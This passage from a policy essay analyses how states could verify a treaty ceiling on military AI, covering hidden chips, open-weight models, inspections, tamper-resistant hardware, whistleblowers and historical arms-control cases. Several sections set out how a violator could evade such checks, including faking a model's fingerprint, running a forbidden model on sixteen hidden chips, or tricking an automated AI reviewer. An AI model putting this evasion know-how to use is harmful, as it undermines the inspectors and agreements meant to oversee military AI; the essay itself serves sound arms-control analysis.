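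Relying on whistleblowers would intrude less on civilians. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would reliably reveal small uses of AI, because such uses involve few people. A whole missile programme would be easier to expose, since many engineers would notice that their design software had suddenly improved. Whether any of them would report it depends on how well the agreement could protect them from their own government.

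### How few chips a weapons laboratory needs

A weapons laboratory could avoid civilian providers by running a model on its own chips, and it would need far fewer than the developer used for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Sixteen chips can run one of the largest open-weight models. They would draw about 16 kilowatts, based on the rate of about one kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a large site.

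Using a model for weapons design can also take far fewer operations than training it. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens would be enough to generate about 44 trillion. If 100 weapons designers each generated 10 million tokens a day for a year, they would use less than 1 per cent as many operations as the training did.

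Most verification methods are not designed to find anything so small. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months. They think network taps and features inside chips might detect smaller uses of a frontier model, but only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Power sensors would probably miss these smaller uses, which fall within the sensors' margin of error.

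Plan A's estimates for a hidden stock, 0.1 per cent and 1.4 per cent of the world's chips, come to about 20,000 and 280,000 chips on today's count of 20.2 million. Plan A can tolerate a stock of that size because it expects the owner to need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. But even 20,000 chips could run more than 1,200 copies of a large model at sixteen chips each, and each copy could serve several designers at once. A hidden stock too small to win a race to superintelligence could therefore still support a large amount of weapons research.

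Counting chips could still limit how much defence research uses forbidden models, even if it could not prevent their use. A laboratory with sixteen chips can run a model that answers its designers' questions, but it cannot run a million AI agents to search for a new codebreaking method.

### Models that anyone can download

Hidden chips are of little use without a model to run on them. An army would need the developer's help or a stolen copy to run a closed model, but it can download an open-weight one.

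The best open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. Some of China's leading models, including DeepSeek's, are open-weight, and the critic of the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China in model quality at perhaps eight months. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about as much, an army can already have a model far more capable than a ceiling set at the level of three years ago would allow.

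Armed forces use such models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examined three years of Chinese military procurement documents and found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the company could not withdraw the copies already on military computers even if China signed an agreement limiting military AI.

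Negotiators could set the ceiling at the level of the best open-weight model, so that it doesn't forbid what armies already have. But defence research would then lag civilian science by much less. In the earlier example of a moving ceiling, a two-year delay produced a lag of 16 years' worth of progress, whereas an eight-month delay would produce about five years' worth.

A ban on releasing more advanced open-weight models would allow a lower ceiling later. Plan A includes one, although the AI Futures Project says the plan could work without it. If the ceiling applied only to the military, the ban would place a heavy burden on civilians. Universities and small companies use open-weight models because they can adapt them, run them cheaply and keep their data private, and they would lose the newest models so that soldiers could not use them. China and the United States would both have to enforce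 the ban, and it would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

Controlling access can therefore enforce a ceiling only above the level of the best open-weight model. To enforce a lower ceiling, inspectors would have to find out what armed forces were running on their own computers.

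## Checking bases, weapons laboratories and fielded weapons

An inspector standing beside a drone cannot tell whether it carries a permitted or a forbidden AI model, because it looks and weighs the same with either. Its crew can also switch from one to the other with a software update. Even an army that complies with the capability ceiling has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from the drone, its base and the laboratory that designed it.

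Harack rates how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack expects that they could after five years of serious effort. He rates their ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. The main obstacle to detailed rules for mobile weapons is political, because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it.

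### Neutron readings from missile canisters

Inspectors in the late 1980s also had to check weapons without seeing inside them, but those weapons gave off a physical signal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, because its range was 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and the SS-25 sat in a sealed canister. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the SS-25 was slightly larger, so the Americans worried that its canister might conceal an SS-20.

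The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through a canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with a detector on the outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

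The tolerance could be that wide because three warheads give off far more neutrons than one. The Soviet Union could have evaded detection by removing two warheads from an SS-20, but the hidden missile would then have been much weaker. The reading also revealed little that the Americans did not already know.

Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that, while trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, no test of an AI system gives evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept. The nearest equivalent to the neutron reading is a model's digital fingerprint, but an inspector has to get it from a computer that the army controls and could program to give a false fingerprint.

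### Managed access to military computers

Under managed access, inspectors enter a secret site, but the host may hide anything unrelated to the agreement. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a trial of this kind in Switzerland. The trial tested whether inspectors could confirm that a military storage site held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR adapted procedures from two earlier arms treaties, obtained satellite images of the site and used radiation measurements to check that the items there were not nuclear.

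At an air base, inspectors enforcing a ceiling could count AI chips, trace network cables and attach the monitoring equipment that civilian data centres would use. They could find an undeclared computer room or a hidden connection to a civilian data centre. They would also learn how much computing power the base had, how it was connected and where an attacker might cut its electricity.

Such visits could begin now but would provide only modest assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. This level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A ceiling would need something close to it, because an army that broke the rule would be actively deceiving its inspectors.

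The existing rules for managed access are also poorly suited to AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover its computer equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves.

Weapons laboratories are also hard to check because they have legitimate uses for AI chips. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulates nuclear weapons on El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 43,000 processors of a type that can also run AI models. One large model could run on sixteen of them, about 0.04 per cent of the machine, so inspectors could count every processor correctly and still miss a model that broke the limits.

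Harack recommends keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. An army could put its permitted models in separate data centres and let inspectors check those, perhaps through a system that hid the computers' location. This would protect a weapons laboratory's secrets, but it would not show that the laboratory had no other AI.

### Chips that prove what they run

The 2025 paper *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a way to check military computers without reading their contents. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's work. The military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks, and only a short signed statement that the chips had followed the rules would leave it. An army could then prove that those chips had run only permitted models without revealing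 what its officers had asked the models.

Rival states would have to trust the second processor, so they could fit two of them, one made by each side, and design the device to lock if the two disagreed. In the paper's example, this raises the cost of the security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Testers from both sides would also take a random sample of finished devices and examine them thoroughly.

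If inspectors tested one device in every 1,000 and a manufacturer had sabotaged 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of those. That might deter a state that needed thousands of sabotaged chips to train a model. But if a weapons laboratory needed only sixteen, the chance that inspectors would test any of them would be less than 2 per cent.

These devices would detect an unlisted model only on the chips they monitored. They would reveal very little if they worked, but a flaw might let a rival spy on military computers or shut them down. According to the paper, states could introduce a basic version fairly soon, but a version that rivals would trust with their military secrets would take much longer. Its physical defences are the hardest part to check, because engineers cannot prove a tamper-resistant case secure in the way they can sometimes prove software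 correct.

### Inspecting weapons in the field

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and lets inspectors examine 50 of them, chosen at random. If one drone in ten carries a forbidden model, the inspectors have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred does, their chance falls to about 40 per cent. Either way, the result is reliable only until the drones' next software update.

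Harack considers several things an army might try to prove about such a weapon, such as that the AI has no control over the trigger. To check this, inspectors would have to study the weapon's wiring, which could reveal much that is unrelated to the agreement. The army could also get round the restriction by having an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire, although the drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy might jam.

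The army could instead show that the drone's computer has too little processing power, memory or electricity to run a forbidden model. This approach suits a capability ceiling well, because a software update cannot add memory. Inspectors would learn the computer's specifications but not necessarily how the drone finds its targets. The hardware limit would have to be low, since small models keep improving. It also would not stop a large model in a distant data centre from directing the drone.

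Proving that an approved model is installed is much harder. Designers might build a device that displays the model's fingerprint, but this could expose the model to theft. They might instead lock a model permanently to one piece of hardware, but this would rule out software updates, which armies make often. Harack estimates very roughly that the necessary hardware might take several years of focused work, and is unsure whether it is feasible.

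An army could instead keep a sealed record of what each weapon did and let a neutral body examine it later, perhaps years after a war. The weapon would release a fingerprint of the record at the time, so that nobody could alter the record undetected afterwards. This needs no speculative technology, but the records might be too large to store, and human examiners would learn much about the army's operations. A delayed check also would not stop an army from using a forbidden model to win the war.

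Chips that enforce the rules themselves might prevent that. Similarly, civilian satellite-navigation receivers already shut down above certain speeds or heights so that nobody can use them to guide a ballistic missile. However, few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in combat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls the use of its devices in weapons "still quite speculative", partly because an army could replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war began.

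In a war, the other side could also examine wreckage without anyone's permission. Its intelligence agencies could identify the chips in a crashed drone and perhaps recover the AI model. That might expose a breach involving thousands of drones, but only after the army had used them. Examining wreckage would not show that a forbidden model had helped design a missile if the missile itself carried no AI.

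### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People can tell inspectors what a laboratory used a model for, which no instrument can detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the most thorough study of how states might use such evidence, lists 28 ways to check a ban on research that would make AI more capable. It does not cover weapons research, but several of the methods could apply to it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects.

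One model for paying informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for the informant's family. States could set up such a scheme immediately. It would expose far more than a neutron detector does, since a weapons designer who leaves the country takes a career's secrets along. Governments therefore punish such people severely, and few come forward.

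Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, there is a 63 per cent chance of a report in the first year. If 30 know, the chance is 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over ten years.

Frontier AI makes the smaller group more likely. Scher points out that once AI can do most AI research by itself, a secret project needs computing power but hardly any human experts. The same would apply to the computer-based part of weapons design, where copies of a model could do work that once required hundreds of engineers.

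Interviews could uncover inconsistencies in what staff say about their work. The method is ready to use, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at a site. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but its presence would also make it dangerous for the researcher to answer honestly. Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not established that they work reliably as a screening tool, although the CIA requires them for its own staff.

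*Research Restriction Verification*, a draft treaty article from *If Anyone Builds It*, would let inspectors monitor where AI researchers work and travel, and would place auditors in high-risk organisations. If states applied this to weapons designers, they would have to give their rivals a list of their most valuable scientists. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in air strikes in June 2025, so few governments would hand over such a list.

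Intelligence agencies can watch hiring, chip purchases and communications without the host's consent. Arms treaties from the 1970s onwards have protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of verification. Most major weapons laboratories have well-known addresses, so the agencies would know where to look. But a laboratory that only runs models leaves few visible traces. If a government learned of a breach from an agent inside the laboratory, it might be unable to publish the evidence without endangering the agent.

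### Verification methods for weapons research

Many of the 28 methods in Scher's study would miss a weapons laboratory that used a forbidden model. Inspectors could watch chip factories or review how developers train large models, but the laboratory would not be making chips or training anything large. Even AI research can be too small to find. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

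Resident auditors would work better inside a declared laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, whereas a Chinese auditor at Los Alamos would see American warhead designs every day.

An automated reviewer could reduce this problem. The laboratory would pass its code, experiment logs and research documents through an AI on an isolated computer, and inspectors would learn only whether it had found a violation. To detect a breach of a capability ceiling, the reviewer would have to look for signs that the laboratory's software had called an unlisted model. Scher notes that it would be difficult to prove that every file went through the reviewer and to make sure that nobody had tricked it. A designer could also consult a forbidden model at another site and enter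 its answer at the laboratory as their own idea.

Surprise inspections might find what the reviewer had missed, because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. States might be equally reluctant to demand entry to a rival's weapons laboratory, especially if the rival could then demand entry to theirs. A laboratory with a few hours' warning could also delete a model, which takes much less time than removing traces of nerve gas from a factory.

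Scher's cheapest method is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly state in writing that no forbidden work is under way. Scher accepts that this would not stop a highly competent violator. It might still help in a weapons laboratory, because managers would have to explain the rule to the signatories, some of whom might later become whistleblowers.

### Judging a laboratory by its results

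Instead of looking inside a laboratory, inspectors could watch for the weapons it produces. Satellites and radars can observe missile flights, and new weapons eventually appear at test ranges or on parade. If a country took three years to field a weapon that normally takes ten, its rivals would suspect that it had used forbidden AI.

Other signs are weaker. The United States can keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, so the most revealing patents may never appear. A sudden stop in scientific publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for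 weapons research.

Budgets would reveal very little about a small breach, because a missile programme could easily hide the cost of sixteen AI chips among its other purchases. Hiring is also ambiguous, since a laboratory might recruit fewer engineers because it relied on forbidden AI or because its budget had been cut.

Judging compliance by results is difficult because weapons research might speed up even if everyone complied. In the earlier illustrative model, civilian science runs at ten times its old pace and permitted AI lets defence research run at twice its old pace. With no spillover, observers would have to distinguish a compliant laboratory working at twice the old pace from a violator working at ten times. If nine tenths of the extra civilian progress spilled over, the compliant laboratory would work at 9.2 times the old pace, and observers could not tell the two apart.

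Results are therefore most informative in fields that civilians do not study, such as the physics of nuclear warheads, but outsiders see the fewest results in those fields. A laboratory can improve a warhead in simulation, and its rivals may never see the design.

Fast progress is also fairly weak evidence of cheating. Suppose an intelligence agency initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. It puts the chance of unusually fast progress at 60 per cent if the rival is cheating and 20 per cent if it is not, because honest laboratories sometimes have good luck, more money or stolen designs. If the agency then sees fast progress, its estimate of the chance of cheating should rise to only 25 per cent, which would justify demanding an inspection but not making an accusation.

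Scher reaches a similar conclusion about testing AI models for unexplained improvements, because nobody can predict accurately how capable a model should be. Watching for new threats to nuclear deterrence would be even more demanding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that, in the long term, states would have to monitor a rival's entire research system to be sure it was not developing an unforeseen technology that threatened deterrence.

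### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest known secret research programme in breach of an arms treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing or producing biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have prohibited research and provided for verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to a history of the programme presented at the University of Maryland (2013).

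At about the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that they wanted to use genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. Soviet biologists had encouraged this by stressing the military value of a field in which they had fallen behind the West.

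Much of the Soviet biological weapons work took place under civilian cover. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that belonged to civilian bodies, including a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Each secret activity had a cover story, which the Soviets called a legend. If an outsider learned that an institute was working on a dangerous virus, the legend might be that it was developing a vaccine (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*).

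Some employees were told cover stories too. Ordinary staff heard that their institute did civilian work, and more trusted staff heard that it was preparing defences against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive, though many others may have guessed. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it too. The same claim about a rival would work equally well in a laboratory that used forbidden AI, because its staff could not check what the rival's laboratory was running.

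In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, giving Western governments an important clue long before they had proof. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter six or seven times, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. The treaty was by then more than 17 years old. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested the first of its new generation of biological agents and had them ready for use, although it had not yet stockpiled them.

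British and American experts began visiting in 1991, but their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation, and that September Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visits to military sites would follow under rules the three governments still had to agree, subject to protection of confidential information. Russian officials then insisted on settling detailed definitions and procedures first, and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s without reaching the military sites, and Zilinskas found in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders.

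The Soviet leadership could not always control the programme either. From 1986 the Politburo set deadlines for destroying the weapons stocks, partly because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The military obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued. Yeltsin later complained that he could not find out what officials were doing. A president could likewise sign a capability ceiling in good faith without knowing which AI systems the weapons laboratories were running.

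The treaty had no inspections, so this history cannot show how well they would work. It does suggest that even the prospect of inspectors can make a government destroy its stocks, but that research is easier to continue in secret. Secret AI work would leave fewer clues than biological weapons work did. Biopreparat needed 20,000-litre fermentation tanks and risked fatal accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk, whereas a forbidden model can run in an ordinary server room and harms nobody if it fails.

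### Which breaches would come to light

Nobody has measured how long inspectors would take to discover a breach of a capability ceiling. The delays in the table are rough judgements based on the methods and cases above, and they assume that states have agreed to inspections and built the monitoring equipment.

| Breach | How others would probably find out | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Many thousands of undeclared chips at a military site | Satellite images, electricity use or missing chips | Months to a few years |
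| Heavy use of an unlisted model on monitored military computers | Random checks of recorded work | Weeks |
| A forbidden model in thousands of drones | Sample inspections or wreckage | Possibly not until a war |
| Frontier AI throughout a large missile programme | A whistleblower or defector | Several years, perhaps more than ten |
| A few designers using a civilian account or sixteen hidden chips | Luck | Perhaps never |

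Late detection does more harm under a ceiling than it did under the biological weapons treaty, because AI can make each year of cheating so productive. If a forbidden model lets defence research run at ten times its old pace instead of twice, the laboratory gains an extra eight years' worth of progress at the old pace for each year it goes undetected. A breach found after three years would have gained it an extra 24 years' worth.

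Few laboratories could gain that much, because they would still have to build and test what they designed. The checks would be most useful against the largest breaches, such as an army running a million AI agents on undeclared chips. They would probably fail to catch a few designers with a forbidden model. If the checks did catch the designers, inspectors could remove the chips, but the designers would keep what they had learned.

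## What pushes armed forces to exceed the limit

A government that has accepted a capability limit has a reason to break it whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose it would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *C* if caught, and that inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*. Its expected gain from cheating is then (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*, which is positive whenever *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 4 and *C* is 1, inspectors have to catch more than 80 per cent of violations to make the expected gain negative. The table gives the probability of detection needed in other cases.

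| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | If being caught costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 89% | 67% | 33% |

The units are arbitrary, and nobody can measure *G* or *C* for a real weapons programme. But the model shows how large a penalty would have to be to make up for weak inspections. Inspectors might never discover a few designers using a forbidden AI model on sixteen hidden chips. If the chance of catching them is 10 per cent and *G* is 4, the penalty has to exceed 36.

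The model also assumes that a government loses its whole gain when inspectors catch it. Under a ceiling, it would keep part of the gain because its designers would keep what they had learned. If the government keeps half of a gain of 4 and the penalty is 1, it is still better off by 1 after being caught, so even certain detection would not deter it. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be larger than what the government can keep.

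Inspectors must also find the breach early enough for other governments to respond before the violator has a weapon it can use. Frontier AI would cut the ten-year missile project in the earlier example to 6.4 years. If rivals learned of it after three years, they would have 3.4 years left. That is long enough to impose sanctions, but a new weapon to counter the missile would arrive three years late if it also took 6.4 years to develop. Rivals would have no such interval to respond to a new codebreaking method.

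### Dry tinder

The further a ceiling keeps defence research behind civilian science, the more a government can gain by breaking it. In the earlier example with no spillover, civilian science was ahead by 40 years' worth of research after five years. Some of that knowledge, such as most of cell biology, would never help a missile designer, but anyone who used frontier AI could turn the rest into weapons.

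Tom Davidson makes a related criticism of Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would hold back AI software from about 2030 while countries went on building data centres. Davidson compares this plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal could therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal barred them from using, and a violator could adopt them all at once.

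A limit on military AI alone would let less unused AI accumulate, because civilians would already be running the best models. Instead, there would be a growing stock of scientific findings that weapons designers had not yet applied.

Davidson's remedy is to stop building computing power and let software advance slowly, which leaves less for a breakout to exploit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative, but objected that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, whereas a rival can destroy a data centre. Scientific knowledge cannot be uninvented either. For a military-only rule, the nearest equivalent to Davidson's remedy is probably a moving ceiling, which rises as civilian science advances. In the earlier example, with civilian science advancing at a steady pace, a two-year delay held the lag at 16 years' worth of research, so the reward for breakout would stop growing.

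### American forces in 2026

American policy is close to the opposite of a ceiling. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January 2026, aims to create an "AI-first" force. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), it requires the armed forces to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated that deadline. The sample clause for a ceiling would have made the same forces wait three years. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracts and hiring unless they come from statute.

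The war with Iran gave commanders a reason to like the policy. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, Maven Smart System. The two systems generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

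These figures suggest that it would be hard to persuade a commander to give up a frontier model, though they don't show that the campaign needed one, since they include no comparison with an older model. Lamberth and Scharre note that it can be easier to ban weapons that armed forces do not yet rely on. That opportunity is passing for AI in targeting, but weapons laboratories may still be at an earlier stage.

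Military use of AI also lags behind policy. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, an army that made good use of permitted models might lose less under a capability limit than its commanders fear. Their argument is less reassuring for a weapons laboratory, where one team with a better model might find a design that everyone else had missed.

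### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the company's military contracts to bar the use of its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human control, according to the Hindustan Times, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. The company had begun with 25 pages of restrictions and reduced them to these two.

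Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found even two limits on the military's use of Anthropic's AI unacceptable. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that AI made mass surveillance possible on a scale the law had not foreseen. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

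In May the Pentagon went from one to eight frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks. In mid-July the Air Force told several of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing Pentagon business. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. As of that August guidance, whether the contractors would have to remove the products depended on the litigation, and the Pentagon could still reinstate the order.

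The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and electronic spying, had permission to keep using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, on an experimental basis despite the wider restrictions. The Hindustan Times reports that the agency was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament".

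Neither side was arguing for a capability ceiling. Anthropic was willing to supply its best models for military work but wanted to restrict some uses. The Pentagon objected to a company making policy, but that objection would carry less weight against a treaty its own government had signed. When the government decided to exclude Anthropic's products, the NSA still obtained an exemption, despite the available alternatives, because it considered the model too useful to lose. A ceiling would exclude every frontier model at once, so anyone drafting such a treaty could expect stronger requests for exceptions. One answer to those requests, suggested by the former official's phrase, is that a ceiling that also bound China would not be unilateral.

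### Evidence from China and Russia

Evidence on China comes largely from outsiders. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, writes that the Chinese military has raced to integrate AI into its weapons, command systems and training. The procurement records CSET studied, which include thousands of AI contracts and short deadlines, support that description better than any official statement.

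Strider, an American company that sells intelligence about foreign organisations, examined 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. It found that 88 had at least one documented tie to the military, the defence industry or entities under US sanctions. This suggests that Chinese forces would have ready access to frontier computing if their government decided to exceed the limit. It is weaker evidence for Strider's own conclusion that the construction served military aims from the beginning, because only about a tenth of the participants had such ties and a similar count of American data centres would include several Pentagon suppliers.

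Most of the military AI that Russia has shown in public is simpler. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a small Nvidia computer and could search for targets by itself. A program that runs on such a computer might fall below any ceiling, so Russia could sign a limit without giving up much that it now uses. It might also be the country most tempted to cheat later, since its own AI companies are well behind and its forces could gain much from foreign open-weight models.

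### Suppliers

A company that refuses military work risks losing it to a competitor, as Anthropic's dispute showed when the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology giants pitching ideas to the government in August to keep their federal contracts. Forethought cites the chip maker Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a mild preview of the pressure that enforcing an AI agreement would meet.

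Even a supplier that wants limits may not want armies to be equal. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped chip smuggling and the copying of their models. A ceiling with a three-year delay would prevent American forces from using any of that lead.

However, some suppliers have less reason to want a ceiling broken. For a company like Google, a contract worth up to $200 million is small compared with its civilian sales. A rule covering all eight suppliers would also remove their fear of losing the business to a competitor. Arms manufacturers have the most to lose, because they have few civilian customers and would have to design their products with weaker tools.

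### War and the fear of secret programmes

War makes cheating harder to deter. A country that fears defeat has more to gain from a better weapon, and less to lose from sanctions because its enemies have already imposed most of them. If *G* rises from 1 to 8 and *C* falls from 4 to 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 89 per cent. Inspectors would probably have left by then, which would make detection less likely.

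In peacetime, a government that does not want new weapons might still cheat because it suspects its rival of cheating. If *G* is 1 and *C* is 4, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to restrain it. The government might then come to think, like the intelligence agency in the earlier example, that there is a one in four chance that its rival is cheating. If the rival is cheating, a secret programme would spare the government a loss of 12. On average that adds 3 to the gain from cheating, so *G* rises to 4 and inspectors need a 50 per cent chance of catching the government to restrain it.

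Suspicion of this kind reinforces itself, because each government's precautions look to the other like the start of a breakout. Good inspections make cheating riskier and also reassure governments that have no wish to cheat.

### States outside the agreement

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best when few countries have to take part, as in the Cold War, when two superpowers could settle most questions between them. A limit could begin with the United States and China, but their armed forces would watch what other countries were doing.

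The naval treaties of the 1930s had escalator clauses that let the parties raise their limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded them. The London treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 14-inch guns. When Japan refused to join, the limit rose to 16 inches, and in 1938 the parties also raised the permitted weight from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They did not know that Japan was already building the Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. An escalator clause in a limit on military AI would have the same problem, because the parties would have no right to inspect an outsider's laboratories.

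### German rearmament under Versailles

A country outside the agreement can also give a member's researchers a place to work. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors stayed in Germany until January 1927.

Germany did much of its forbidden research abroad. In the Soviet Union, the German army tested aircraft and trained pilots at Lipetsk, ran a tank school near Kazan and experimented with poison gas at a site called Tomka. In 1922 German shipyards opened a design office in The Hague with secret support from the navy. The office designed submarines for foreign customers, and the boats that Finland and Spain built to its plans became prototypes for Germany's own.

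Other work moved into fields the treaty did not cover. The treaty did not mention rockets, and around 1930 the army began a rocket programme that eventually produced the V-2 missile. Gliding was legal, so clubs taught it to thousands of young Germans, some of whom later joined the air force.

The victors knew about many of the violations but did not punish them, which Dodge and Hochberg blame on a lack of political will. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the German government fell, but the inspectors still left the next month.

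A weapons laboratory under a ceiling could use the same two routes. It could send a design problem to a company in a country outside the agreement, which would be far easier than it was for Germany to send pilots and aircraft to Lipetsk. Or it could concentrate on work the ceiling didn't cover, such as narrow models and adapted civilian products. The German case is a poorer guide to how much governments would want to cheat, because Versailles left Germany's neighbours armed, whereas a ceiling would also restrain a country's rivals.

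### Reciprocity and penalties

Lamberth and Scharre think mutual restraint is the main reason states keep such agreements, and that it matters more than whether a treaty is legally binding. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas, each declared that it would no longer be bound if another country broke the ban.

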